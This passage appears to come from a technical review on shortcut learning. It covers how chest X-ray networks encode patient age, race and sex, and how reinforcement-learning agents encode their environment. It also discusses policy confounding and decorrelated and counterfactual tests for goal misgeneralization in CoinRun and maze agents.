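The result was different for acne, in a network that classifies skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. But changing how strongly the network encoded age did not consistently change its fairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that age shortcuts were probably not the main cause of the unfairness. They suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or the training data containing too few of them.

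The results for effusion and acne differ less than those conclusions suggest. A correlation of −0.224 (p = 0.016) for effusion in the original data counted as a shortcut, while −0.177 (p = 0.075) for acne did not. The acne result is only weak evidence of a shortcut, but it does not rule one out.

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. Their method would therefore miss a network that used age but made equal errors at every age. They also say it detects shortcuts but doesn't measure their size. Since each factor produces a different network, the result describes a way of training rather than any one finished network. Training a network to discard age may also make it discard signs of disease that become more common with age. In the original effusion data, networks that encoded age less were slightly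 fairer but also less accurate.

### Fairness gaps across networks and at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same relationship in many more networks. They trained 3,456 on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the patient attribute, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well a probe predicted the attribute and how much the rate of missed disease differed between two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100.

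Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for the label "no finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and sex. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the networks used demographic shortcuts, although they note that a network can encode an attribute without using it.

The strong correlations don't show whether the networks used the attribute. A training setting might both strengthen the encoding and widen the gap without one causing the other. A gap between age groups also doesn't necessarily mean the network made a mistake. If cardiomegaly is more common in older people, a network that correctly gives them higher probabilities will tend to miss more cases among young people when everyone has the same threshold. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind for "no finding",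 where networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease), with a correlation of −0.85.

Several training methods reduced the gaps without much loss of accuracy on new X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Some gave more weight to groups on which the network performed badly, and others trained it to discard the attribute. But the improvement did not reliably carry over to X-rays from other collections. When the diagnosis was effusion and the attribute was age, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were also fairer on the other collections (correlation 0.98). For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the others (−0.50). The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute tested.

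Across 42 external test settings, the networks chosen for encoding the attribute least had smaller gaps than those chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston. One possible explanation is that some networks had small gaps in Boston because they used the attribute to offset a local difference, like the network that adds 0.5 back to correct for a scanner. At a hospital without that difference, the same correction would create a gap. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result is a good reason to measure encoding even when nobody has shown that a network uses the attribute.

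### Removing attributes from frozen features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed the information directly. They took features from six pretrained networks for 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images and considered 24 patient attributes and ten X-ray findings. For each attribute, they

1. predicted every feature from the attribute with a linear regression;
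2. subtracted the prediction from the feature, which removes the part that the attribute can predict linearly;
3. trained a new linear classifier for the finding on what was left; and
4. measured how far the AUROC had fallen.

| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
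| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 |

Probes predicted sex better than any other attribute, but removing it made almost no difference. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the patient records predicted the fall after its removal much better than the probe's score did, and explained 50.6% of the variation in the falls. Among attributes with only two values, adding the probe's score explained just 0.6 percentage points more.

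A large fall does not necessarily mean that the classifier relied on a confound. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, so removing information about it also removes signs of those findings.

Performance also differed by race, with the AUROC for the best-served racial group exceeding that for the worst-served by 0.069 on average. In the six networks used for the removal test, subtracting race reduced this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. When Kim and colleagues also subtracted heart failure and atrial fibrillation, the gap widened to 0.079. The worst-served group differed from finding to finding, and the groups' AUROCs averaged over findings were close, between 0.752 and 0.767. Part of the gap is random variation in the smaller groups.

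The same pattern appeared in CheXzero, a network trained on X-rays and their written reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) had reported that CheXzero encoded sex, age and race more accurately than three experienced radiologists could identify them. Kim and colleagues found a racial gap of 0.059 in the network, but removing race lowered its AUROC by only 0.0013.

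The main weakness of this test is that the researchers trained a new classifier after removing the attribute. The fall in AUROC therefore measures how well a classifier can perform without the information, not whether the original one used it. In the corridor, agent B's hidden state was (g, e), and its actions depended heavily on e. Subtracting everything e predicts from that state would leave g − 0.8e, which always has the same sign as g. A newly trained classifier could then identify the goal every time, and the test would show no loss.

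The removal was also only linear, and after it a small nonlinear network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. The linear classifiers in the study could make little use of what remained, but a nonlinear one might. When Kim and colleagues removed five of the attributes nonlinearly, the order was the same. Removing sex or race still had the smallest effect, about a fifth as large as removing heart failure.

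Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, also removed sex, race and age linearly from frozen features, and the gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups became smaller. Kim and colleagues had found no consistent change in the age gaps after removing age together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, but they measured gaps in AUROC, while Askari and Golnari measured how often the network called ill patients healthy at a fixed threshold. If a classifier mainly uses age to raise or lower everyone's score within an age group, removing age will change the underdiagnosis gaps and leave the AUROC gaps nearly the same.

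### Changing the X-ray

Researchers can also change the image before it reaches the network. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR images after blacking out everything beyond a margin around the lungs, cropping the image to a box around the lungs, or evening out the local contrast. They tested the networks on CheXpert.

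| Preparation of the image | Race AUROC | Diagnostic AUROC | Difference in diagnostic AUROC between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Lung masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Lung cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast evening | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping is a good way to reduce the risk of racial bias, because it lowered the race score with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. They infer from the weaker encoding that the models are less likely to use race, but the last column gives little support for that inference. Masking lowered the race score most but did not reduce the difference between races, whereas contrast evening slightly reduced the difference without lowering the race score. These changes are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

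It is also unclear whether cropping made the networks encode less about race. On new MIMIC-CXR images, the race score was 0.64 with or without cropping. The researchers trained the race probe on MIMIC-CXR too, so the lower score on CheXpert may only mean that the probe worked less well on another hospital's images.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested trained networks with counterfactual images. They used an image generator to produce 16 versions of each X-ray, showing how it might look for a male or female patient at each of eight ages between 20 and 90. An ordinary network for diagnosing effusion, trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, changed its diagnosis for 14.3% of these versions. This is fairly direct evidence that the diagnoses depended on how age and sex appear in the image, though it doesn't show how much each contributed.

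The size of the effect is harder to judge. Networks the researchers trained on heavily skewed data changed their diagnoses only slightly more often (15.8% for data skewed by sex and 17.4% for data skewed by age). Some of the changes may come from flaws in the generated images, or from the generator altering signs of disease along with age. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem by including control images that don't involve a generator. It varied how strongly effusion was correlated with the view (whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back) and found shortcuts that accuracy figures had not revealed.

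### Why the results for race differ

Brown and colleagues found that networks that detect cardiomegaly used race as a shortcut, while Kim and colleagues found that removing race barely lowered AUROC. Both results could be correct. Kim and colleagues averaged over ten findings and report that race was associated mainly with a few of them, so the average could hide greater use of race for one finding. They also measured AUROC, whereas Brown and colleagues compared error rates between groups. As the two-group example showed, a network can use race in a way that changes error rates a lot but AUROC very little.

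The networks were also trained differently. Brown and colleagues trained all the layers on the diagnosis, so training could create features that combine race with signs of disease. Kim and colleagues kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. Hospitals often use networks whose features have been trained further. When Kim and colleagues trained one of their networks further, its features changed considerably, but they did not establish whether the network came to depend more on race.

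Subtracting a linear prediction of an attribute leaves nonlinear information about it in place. Training a network to discard the attribute can remove more, but it may also change how the network detects disease. For example, Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a network to separate disease from age, sex and ethnicity. This reduced the demographic structure in its disease features by 59% on their own measure, and they report better fairness with a slight loss of accuracy. The gain in fairness could come from less use of demographic information or from better disease features.

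How strongly a model encodes an attribute does not determine how much its diagnosis depends on that attribute. The attribute's correlation with the diagnosis in the training data appears to matter more. Brown and colleagues found a much stronger shortcut when they increased that correlation, and Kim and colleagues found larger losses for attributes more closely associated with the finding.

Researchers still don't know how much ordinary diagnostic networks use race, or how many wrong diagnoses result. They also don't agree on why performance for pleural effusion is lower in Black patients. The most direct test of whether a trained network uses race would be to change the information about race in its activations while leaving its last layer unchanged, and none of these studies did that.

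## Why would an agent encode its environment or its reward without acting on them?

An agent may encode which environment it is in because this helps it predict reward, because its memory keeps traces of what it has seen, or because its network passes on much of its input. The policy doesn't have to use the information in any of these cases. Unlike X-ray networks, agents can also create confounds. If an agent always behaves the same way, otherwise unrelated variables become correlated, and the agent may then act on the wrong one.

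### From X-rays to agents

The main elements of the X-ray dispute have counterparts for agents:

| X-ray network | Agent |
|---|---|
| Hospital site | Environment identity |
| Diagnosis | Action |
| Disease rate at each site | Reward rate in each environment |
| Test at a new hospital | Test in a new environment |

The match between disease rates and reward rates is the weakest. A hospital's disease rate indicates which diagnosis is more likely to be right, but an environment's reward rate indicates only how much reward to expect, not which action is right. Knowing the environment helps the policy only if different actions tend to earn reward in different environments, as in the corridor example.

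An agent's actions partly determine what it sees next, whereas a diagnosis does not change the X-ray. The agent's activations may therefore reveal which environment it is in because they reflect the path it took. Several actions may also be equally good. A robot that passes obstacles on the left in one simulator and on the right in the other uses information about which simulator it is in, but it may lose no reward by doing so.

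Agents are easier to experiment on, however, because a simulator can put the agent in the same position twice and change only the floor colour. Researchers who want to know how a patient's X-ray would have looked at another hospital have to edit the image or generate a new one.

### Predicting reward and choosing actions

An agent's trunk is the set of layers that its policy and value function share. Let h be the trunk's output, V(h) the predicted future reward and R the reward the agent goes on to collect. Training adjusts both the trunk and the value function's own weights to reduce the error (V(h) − R)². This pushes the trunk to encode anything that predicts R, even if the policy gives that information zero weight.

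Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, a game in the Procgen benchmark, which generates levels automatically. Two levels start with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, and the best action in both is to move right, but a standard agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and the value function discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, the starting values would be 10 × 0.99²⁴ = 7.9 and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.1. Since the agent can't see how long the level is, it can only predict this difference by recognising the level, perhaps from its black or blue background. A probe on the trunk could then identify the level even though the policy doesn't require that information.

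Raileanu and Fergus argue that this also harms the policy. They trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm, on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new ones but predicted value less accurately, as we would expect if accurate predictions came from memorising levels.

They then gave the policy and the value function separate networks. The policy network also learned to predict the advantage of each action, which is the expected reward after taking that action minus the average expected reward in the same situation. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100, this agent scored 131 on its training levels and 162 on new ones. A version whose policy network predicted value instead of advantage did worse on new levels, even though it also had a separate value network. This is good evidence that learning to predict value can make a policy generalise worse.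 The evidence that background features are responsible is less direct, although Raileanu and Fergus also report that a version of their agent responds less to cosmetic changes in the image.

### How much level information does a policy carry?

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) estimated the mutual information between Procgen agents' activations and the training level. When the actor (the policy's network) and the critic (the value function's network) were separate, the actor's activations carried 20% less level information than those of a shared trunk, and the critic's carried 35% more. This fits the idea that value prediction encourages a network to encode the level, but the actor still kept about 52% of the level information available in its observations, compared with 65% for the shared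 trunk.

More level information did not always go with worse performance. PPG, an algorithm related to PPO, periodically trains the actor's network to predict value as well. Its separate actor kept about 76% of the available level information, yet PPG agents perform better than PPO agents. Garcin and colleagues varied this extra training and found that the additional updates accounted for most of the increase in level information. Performance improved only when the updates used large and varied batches of data.

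Even a perfect policy may carry some information about the level. Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The most compact representation it could use has two values, "accept" and "reject". Suppose 10% of parts are defective in one level and 50% in another, and both levels are equally common. Someone who saw only the agent's decisions, and guessed the second level after every "reject" and the first after every "accept", would be right 70% of the time. The agent would still be making the correct decision about each part without using the level.

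Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose when it moves from its n training levels to the full range of levels:

loss ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / n).

Here I(Z; L) is the mutual information between the actor's activations Z and the level L, and the expected reward always lies between −D/2 and D/2. If there are 200 equally common training levels, activations that identify the level perfectly have I(Z; L) = ln 200, or about 5.3. With D = 20, the loss is then at most 4.6 points and could be zero.

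The proof starts from a tighter limit in *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which depends on how much information the policy's output carries about the level. The output can't carry more of this information than the activations do, but it can carry much less. Garcin and colleagues write that a large amount of information about the level in the activations implies overfitting. Their theorem doesn't support this, because an actor could encode every level perfectly and have a policy that ignores nearly all of that information.

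### Traces in memory

An agent with memory carries part of its earlier activations forward, so a variable can remain decodable long after it was last visible. *ALER* (2026) describes a maze where the agent sees a cue at the start and has to work out the required turn at later junctions. In a version that combined several rules, a probe on the agent's recurrent state at the junctions scored 0.98 for the initial cue but only 0.70 for the required turn. The cue is relevant to the task, but a nuisance variable such as the colour of the first room might persist in the same way.

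Untrained networks also pass on information from their input, as the random-weights result on race in X-rays showed. But agents don't encode everything they could work out from what they see. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to control hidden automata, simple machines whose internal state changes in a fixed way with each new symbol. In one task, the agent sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, chooses about half of them itself, and earns a reward if the final number of 1s is even. To do well, it has to track whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even.

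A network trained directly to predict this state did so perfectly. In agents that learned from reward with a weak algorithm, a linear probe for the state beat the majority-class baseline by only 1 to 2 percentage points. With PPO the gain was 13 to 20 points, out of a possible 46 or so. Successful decoding is therefore less surprising for a variable that is visible in the input, such as floor colour, than for one the agent has to calculate from its history. If a calculated variable is decodable, training probably contributed to that, although the policy may still not use the variable. Allchin treats a decodable state with low reward as a separate kind of failure, which he calls a planning gap.

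### Confounds created by the agent's own habits

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes policy confounding, in which an agent's behaviour can create a correlation that the agent then relies on. The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. Only at the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that shows which goal is correct. It always sees its own location and can remember past observations. It receives +1 at the correct goal, −1 at the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step.

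An agent that knows the shortest routes goes up immediately after a green signal and down after a purple one. From then on, being on the upper path always means that the signal was green. The agent can forget the signal and choose the goal from its location alone, without losing any reward. This link between location and signal exists only because the agent keeps to its two routes, and is not built into the maze.

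The formal definition compares what the agent usually experiences with what is possible. Let s be the full situation, Φ(s) the variables that the agent keeps from it, and a an action. The policy π confounds the representation Φ if, for some s and a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward in situations that the agent reaches by following its policy. On the right, do(Φ(s)) means setting the chosen variables directly and considering every situation that shares those values, including ones the agent never reaches. If Φ is just the location, the reward at the green goal is +1 on the left side, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. On the right side it can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

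Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and tested them in a version of the maze with a patch of ice, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. Performance on the icy maze improved at first, then fell as the agents settled into their usual routes. The ice changes the maze as well as breaking the correlation, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the agents had stopped using the signal.

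A counterfactual test makes that explanation much more convincing. The researchers gave the policy the same ten past observations twice, changing only the colour of the signal, and compared the action probabilities. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected these probabilities near the end of the maze, but after 100,000 steps it affected them only at the start.

Location isn't a nuisance variable in this maze, since the agent needs it to find its way. Habits can also make a policy depend on something the task never requires. In another of the paper's examples, the agent walks the same route every time and can see a timer. It could choose every action from the timer alone, because its position can always be worked out from the time. If something delayed it by one step, all its later actions would come too early.

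*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a correlate of reward that arises similarly. An agent has to reach a goal, and its movement ripples the water. If it always goes straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, even though the water would become still wherever the agent stopped. One version of the task adds random obstacles, partly because they may force the agent to stop elsewhere, which would weaken the correlation.

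Wider experience also helped in the mazes. Suau and colleagues trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, including steps collected under earlier policies. These agents handled the icy maze when they stored 100,000 steps, but their performance there declined during training when they stored only the last 10,000. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the icy maze, but not in a task where the agent has to fetch a key before going to a door and can learn to infer from its location that it already has the key. The experiments all use small grid worlds, so they show how policy confounding happens but not how common it is in large agents.

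A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), argues that training on advantages makes such habits less likely. Suppose that when the agent reaches the upper end of the maze, the signal was green 90% of the time and going on earns +1, while the other 10% of the time it was purple and going on earns −1. Subtracting the average reward of 0.8 gives an advantage of 0.2 in the common case and −1.8 in the rare one. Each rare example therefore has nine times as much influence as a common one, whereas with raw rewards their influence would be equal. But if the agent never meets the rare case, the advantage of the common one is zero, and training can't correct the habit.

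Suau's experiments support this argument in three simple environments. But PPO agents failed in the icy maze even though PPO uses advantage estimates, so advantages can't be a complete solution. Suau also finds that batch size and how the advantages are normalised can strongly affect which variables the agent learns to use.

Policy confounding can also make a probe's results misleading. In the maze, a probe trained on the agent's usual episodes could recover the signal perfectly from activations that hold only the current location, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent still remembers the signal. To tell the difference, the researcher could test the probe after the agent slips on the ice. The probe would give the wrong signal if it depends on location, but would still give the right one if it depends on a real memory.

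### When should an agent use its environment's identity?

The best action sometimes depends on the environment. Garcin and colleagues model this with a contextual Markov decision process, in which a context c stays fixed during each episode and can change the rewards, the effects of actions and what the agent sees. The policy can ignore c if c changes only the appearance of the environment, but it may need c if c changes what the actions do.

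Suppose the steering is reversed in the grey simulator, so that the command "right" moves the robot left. If the goal side and the simulator are independent, a robot that ignores which simulator it is in can't reach the goal more than 50% of the time, while one that uses this information can always reach it. Environment identity isn't a nuisance variable in this case. Removing it would lower performance, but that wouldn't show that the robot relied on a confound.

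The robot could still identify the simulator in a fragile way. If it uses the floor colour to decide whether the steering is reversed, it will fail once someone repaints the floor. A robot that tries a small movement and watches the result would not have this problem. Both robots use the environment's identity correctly in training, but only the first relies on a confound to identify the environment.

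High reward in training doesn't show that using environment identity is legitimate. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* proves that the best policy for a limited set of training levels can differ from the best policy for all levels. An agent that can't see round a corner might recognise level 17 and remember that the exit is on the left. This helps whenever it plays level 17, but not in a new level that looks similar. Using environment identity is legitimate when the environment changes the best action in the situations where people will use the agent.

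### Baselines for probing an agent

A probe for environment identity will often beat chance for reasons that have little to do with what the agent learned. Probing an untrained network of the same design first shows how much information passes through without any learning. If the probe does better on the trained network, training made the environment easier to decode, but the value function may be the reason. Probing agents with separate policy and value networks helps test this, because the value function doesn't directly train the policy's activations.

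It is also useful to compare probes on an agent's internal states with probes on its raw input. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, for its future moves. It also trains probes on the raw observation to test how much the probes can compute on their own. For language-model agents, *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) compares probes on hidden states with controls that use only the surface text or observable metadata, and describes its results as predictive rather than causal.

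Activations can't contain more information about the environment than everything the agent has seen so far. If a probe on the activations scores better than a probe on that full history, the network has made the information easier to extract. Scoring better than a probe on the current observation alone may only mean that the agent has memory.

When the variable is a property of whole levels, such as whether a level is indoors, a probe can score well by recognising individual levels. To check for this, the experimenter can give each level a random "yes" or "no" as a control label and keep it fixed across episodes. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, it is probably recognising individual levels. Testing the probe on levels outside its training set is a stricter check. The experimenter also has to keep each episode entirely in the training set or entirely in the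 test set, as Allchin does, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Allchin also scores probes by how much of the possible improvement over the majority class they achieve, (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority). If 90% of the cases come from one environment, a probe with 95% accuracy achieves only half of that improvement.

Finally, the experimenter should compare episodes in which the agent took the same path. In the corridor, a probe given only agent A's latest action could usually identify the simulator, even though agent A ignored which simulator it was in. The experimenter can replay the same actions from the same starting position in both simulators and train the probe on the resulting activations, or compare only moments at which the agent has the same position, goal and recent actions. Allchin makes a related check by probing the agent both on its own episodes and on random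 play, since a trained agent may visit only a few states, which makes the current one easier to guess. If the probe's score falls to chance once the paths match, the activations encoded the agent's path, and the probe could decode the environment only because the path was correlated with it.

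## Which behavioural tests show that an agent's actions depend on a confound?

A probe that beats all of these baselines still shows only that the agent encodes its environment. Researchers can test whether the agent acts on this information by changing the situation and observing what the agent does, without looking at its activations. A decorrelated test measures how much reward the agent loses when a confound is no longer correlated with the rewarded action. A counterfactual test measures how much the agent's action probabilities change when only the nuisance variable changes.

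In several decorrelated tests, game-playing agents have competently pursued something that merely accompanied the reward in training. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization.

### The decorrelated test

The experimenter first names the confound and the feature that the reward was meant to follow, such as the floor colour and the side of the goal in the corridor. The test then has four steps:

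1. Build one set of new situations in which the confound and the intended feature go together, as in training, and another in which they vary independently. Keep everything else the same on average, such as the length of the levels and the number of obstacles.
2. Stop training the agent, so that it can't learn from the test.
3. Run the agent in both sets and compare its average reward.
4. Do the same with a reference agent that trained on decorrelated situations.

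The loss for a policy π is

L(π) = J_together(π) − J_apart(π),

where J is the average reward in each set. The decorrelated situations may also be harder for other reasons, and subtracting the reference agent's loss, L(π) − L(π_ref), corrects for this. If the agent's average reward falls from 9 to 5 and the reference agent's falls from 9 to 8, for example, three of the four lost points remain for the confound to explain.

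Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a similar correction called regret. It is the gap between what the best possible policy would earn in a level θ and what the agent earns there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. If the reference agent is optimal and J is measured in the same way as V, the corrected loss is exactly the increase in average regret.

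Only some levels can reveal whether an agent relies on a confound. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that a level distinguishes the confound from the true goal if some policy that pursues the confound perfectly would earn clearly less than the best possible reward. A maze with cheese in the corner can't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that seeks the corner.

Averaging over levels where the confound and the goal agree makes an agent's reliance on the confound look smaller. For example, Agent B's 19.3-point loss in the corridor understates its reliance on floor colour, because floor colour and goal side still agreed in half of the independent cases.

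### The counterfactual test

Let x be everything the agent has observed up to some moment, and let x′ be the same record with only the nuisance variable changed. The size of the effect is

C = average over x of ½ Σ_a |π(a | x) − π(a | x′)|,

where the sum covers every available action a. C is 0 if the change never affects the action probabilities, and 1 if it always makes the agent choose from an entirely different set of actions. It is 0.482 for agent B in the corridor and 0 for agent A.

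In an episode with many steps, the first changed action puts the agent on a different path. It then sees different things, so its later actions may differ for reasons that have little to do with the floor colour. To avoid this, the experimenter can record one episode and show the agent the recorded observations twice, once unchanged and once with the floor repainted. The agent's new choices don't affect what it sees next, so at each step the two versions have the same position, goal, obstacles and past actions.

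If the agent has memory, the experimenter must also rebuild that memory from the repainted record, because it would otherwise still contain traces of the old colour. Suau and colleagues' test of the coloured signal in their maze met these conditions.

Measuring the effect on reward requires a different version of the test, in which both episodes continue freely from the same starting point. The agent can lose a lot of reward even when C is small. For example, if a grey floor adds a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at every step, the agent survives only 36% of 50-step episodes. A large C can also be harmless, as with the robot that passes obstacles on a different side in each simulator.

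Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new image. Blurring or masking pixels can produce images that the game would never show, and the network may respond to them unusually. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which change something relevant along with the intended variable. For instance, moving an agent to a place with a different background also changes its distance from the goal.

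Atrey and colleagues used their method to test a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks. The claim, based on saliency maps, was that an agent had learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks. When the researchers mirrored the bricks, the highlighted area did not move with the tunnel. This is evidence against a general habit of aiming at tunnels, although they compared saliency maps, not actions. They also found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

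### Moving the coin and the cheese

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

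Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another experiment, Keys and Chests, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned reward only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

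The share of coins that an agent collects can be misleading, because an agent that only runs to the right will hit some of them by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a baseline agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it usually sought the coin.

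With so many levels, the remaining 3.63 points are probably not due to chance. But they don't show that the agent sought the coin, because it had also learned to avoid monsters and lava and so could get further than the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues think this explains the difference, and they show a case where the agent, with the coin visible behind it, kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

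They also tested an agent built with their proprietary method. This agent collected unlabelled images from the new levels, and a human chose between two candidate goals. After further training on such levels, it got the coin 71.70% of the time. The standard agent therefore missed many coins that this one could reach, although some of the improvement may have come from the extra practice.

An invisible coin is a better baseline than a random agent, because it keeps the agent's skill the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so seeing the coin hardly affected how often they reached it. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a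 visible coin less often than an invisible one, so those agents may have had some tendency to go for the coin.

CoinRun also shows why an agent's value function is a poor guide to its policy. Langosco and colleagues compared predicted reward across 950 images and found that it was much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the value function typically predicted the most reward just to the left of the wall, but the agent went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The value function had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, so a test on the value function alone would have identified the wrong confound.

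### How much variety prevents the failure?

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of training levels made goal misgeneralization much less common, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. This is good evidence that the correlation between the coin and the end of the level caused the failure, since agents trained slightly differently could handle the same kind of test.

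Shah and colleagues changed the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins throughout it. The maze agent needed more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested smaller shares of varied levels in three of their own environments and found that a small share isn't always enough.

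| Study | Environment | Confound | Share of varied levels that largely prevented the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | CoinRun | Right end of the level | 2% (smallest share tested) |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Maze with cheese | Top left corner | about 10% |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Maze with cheese and a dish | Dish | about 1% |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Keys and chests | Collecting keys | about 10% |

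A theorem in the same paper helps explain why training may not correct the agent. If the total reward in every level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels distinguish the confound from the true goal, an agent that follows the confound everywhere loses at most α on average. With α at 1%, its training score could be within 0.01 of the maximum, yet it could still fail whenever the correlation breaks. A high training score is therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't rely on a confound. The theorem shows that such agents can exist, but not how often training produces them.

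### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. To investigate this result, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

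Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a problem with the original test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. They redrew the objects to remove this difference.

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which suggests that they followed colour. But when the line was green, many preferred it to the yellow gem, which suggests that they followed shape. Others still went for the gem.

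The way the agents receive colour probably explains their choices. Each image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green. An agent that detects its goal through the red channel responds to a yellow gem but not to a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line had learned to use the green channel. A yellow gem also appears in that channel, so shape may still have influenced the choice.

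To test this explanation, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer a yellow gem to a red line, as we would expect if they used the green channel. This relationship explained 56% of the variation between agents, so the choice of channel appears to matter a lot but is not the whole explanation.

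These results show that an agent may rely on something other than the variable the experimenter had in mind, and that a finding about one agent may not apply to another with the same training. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Developers should therefore test the agent that people will use, and researchers making claims about a training method should test many seeds.

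More recent work found the opposite preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another, and tested each agent in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. The study used different objects and larger images, so there is no reason to expect all agents to have the same preference.

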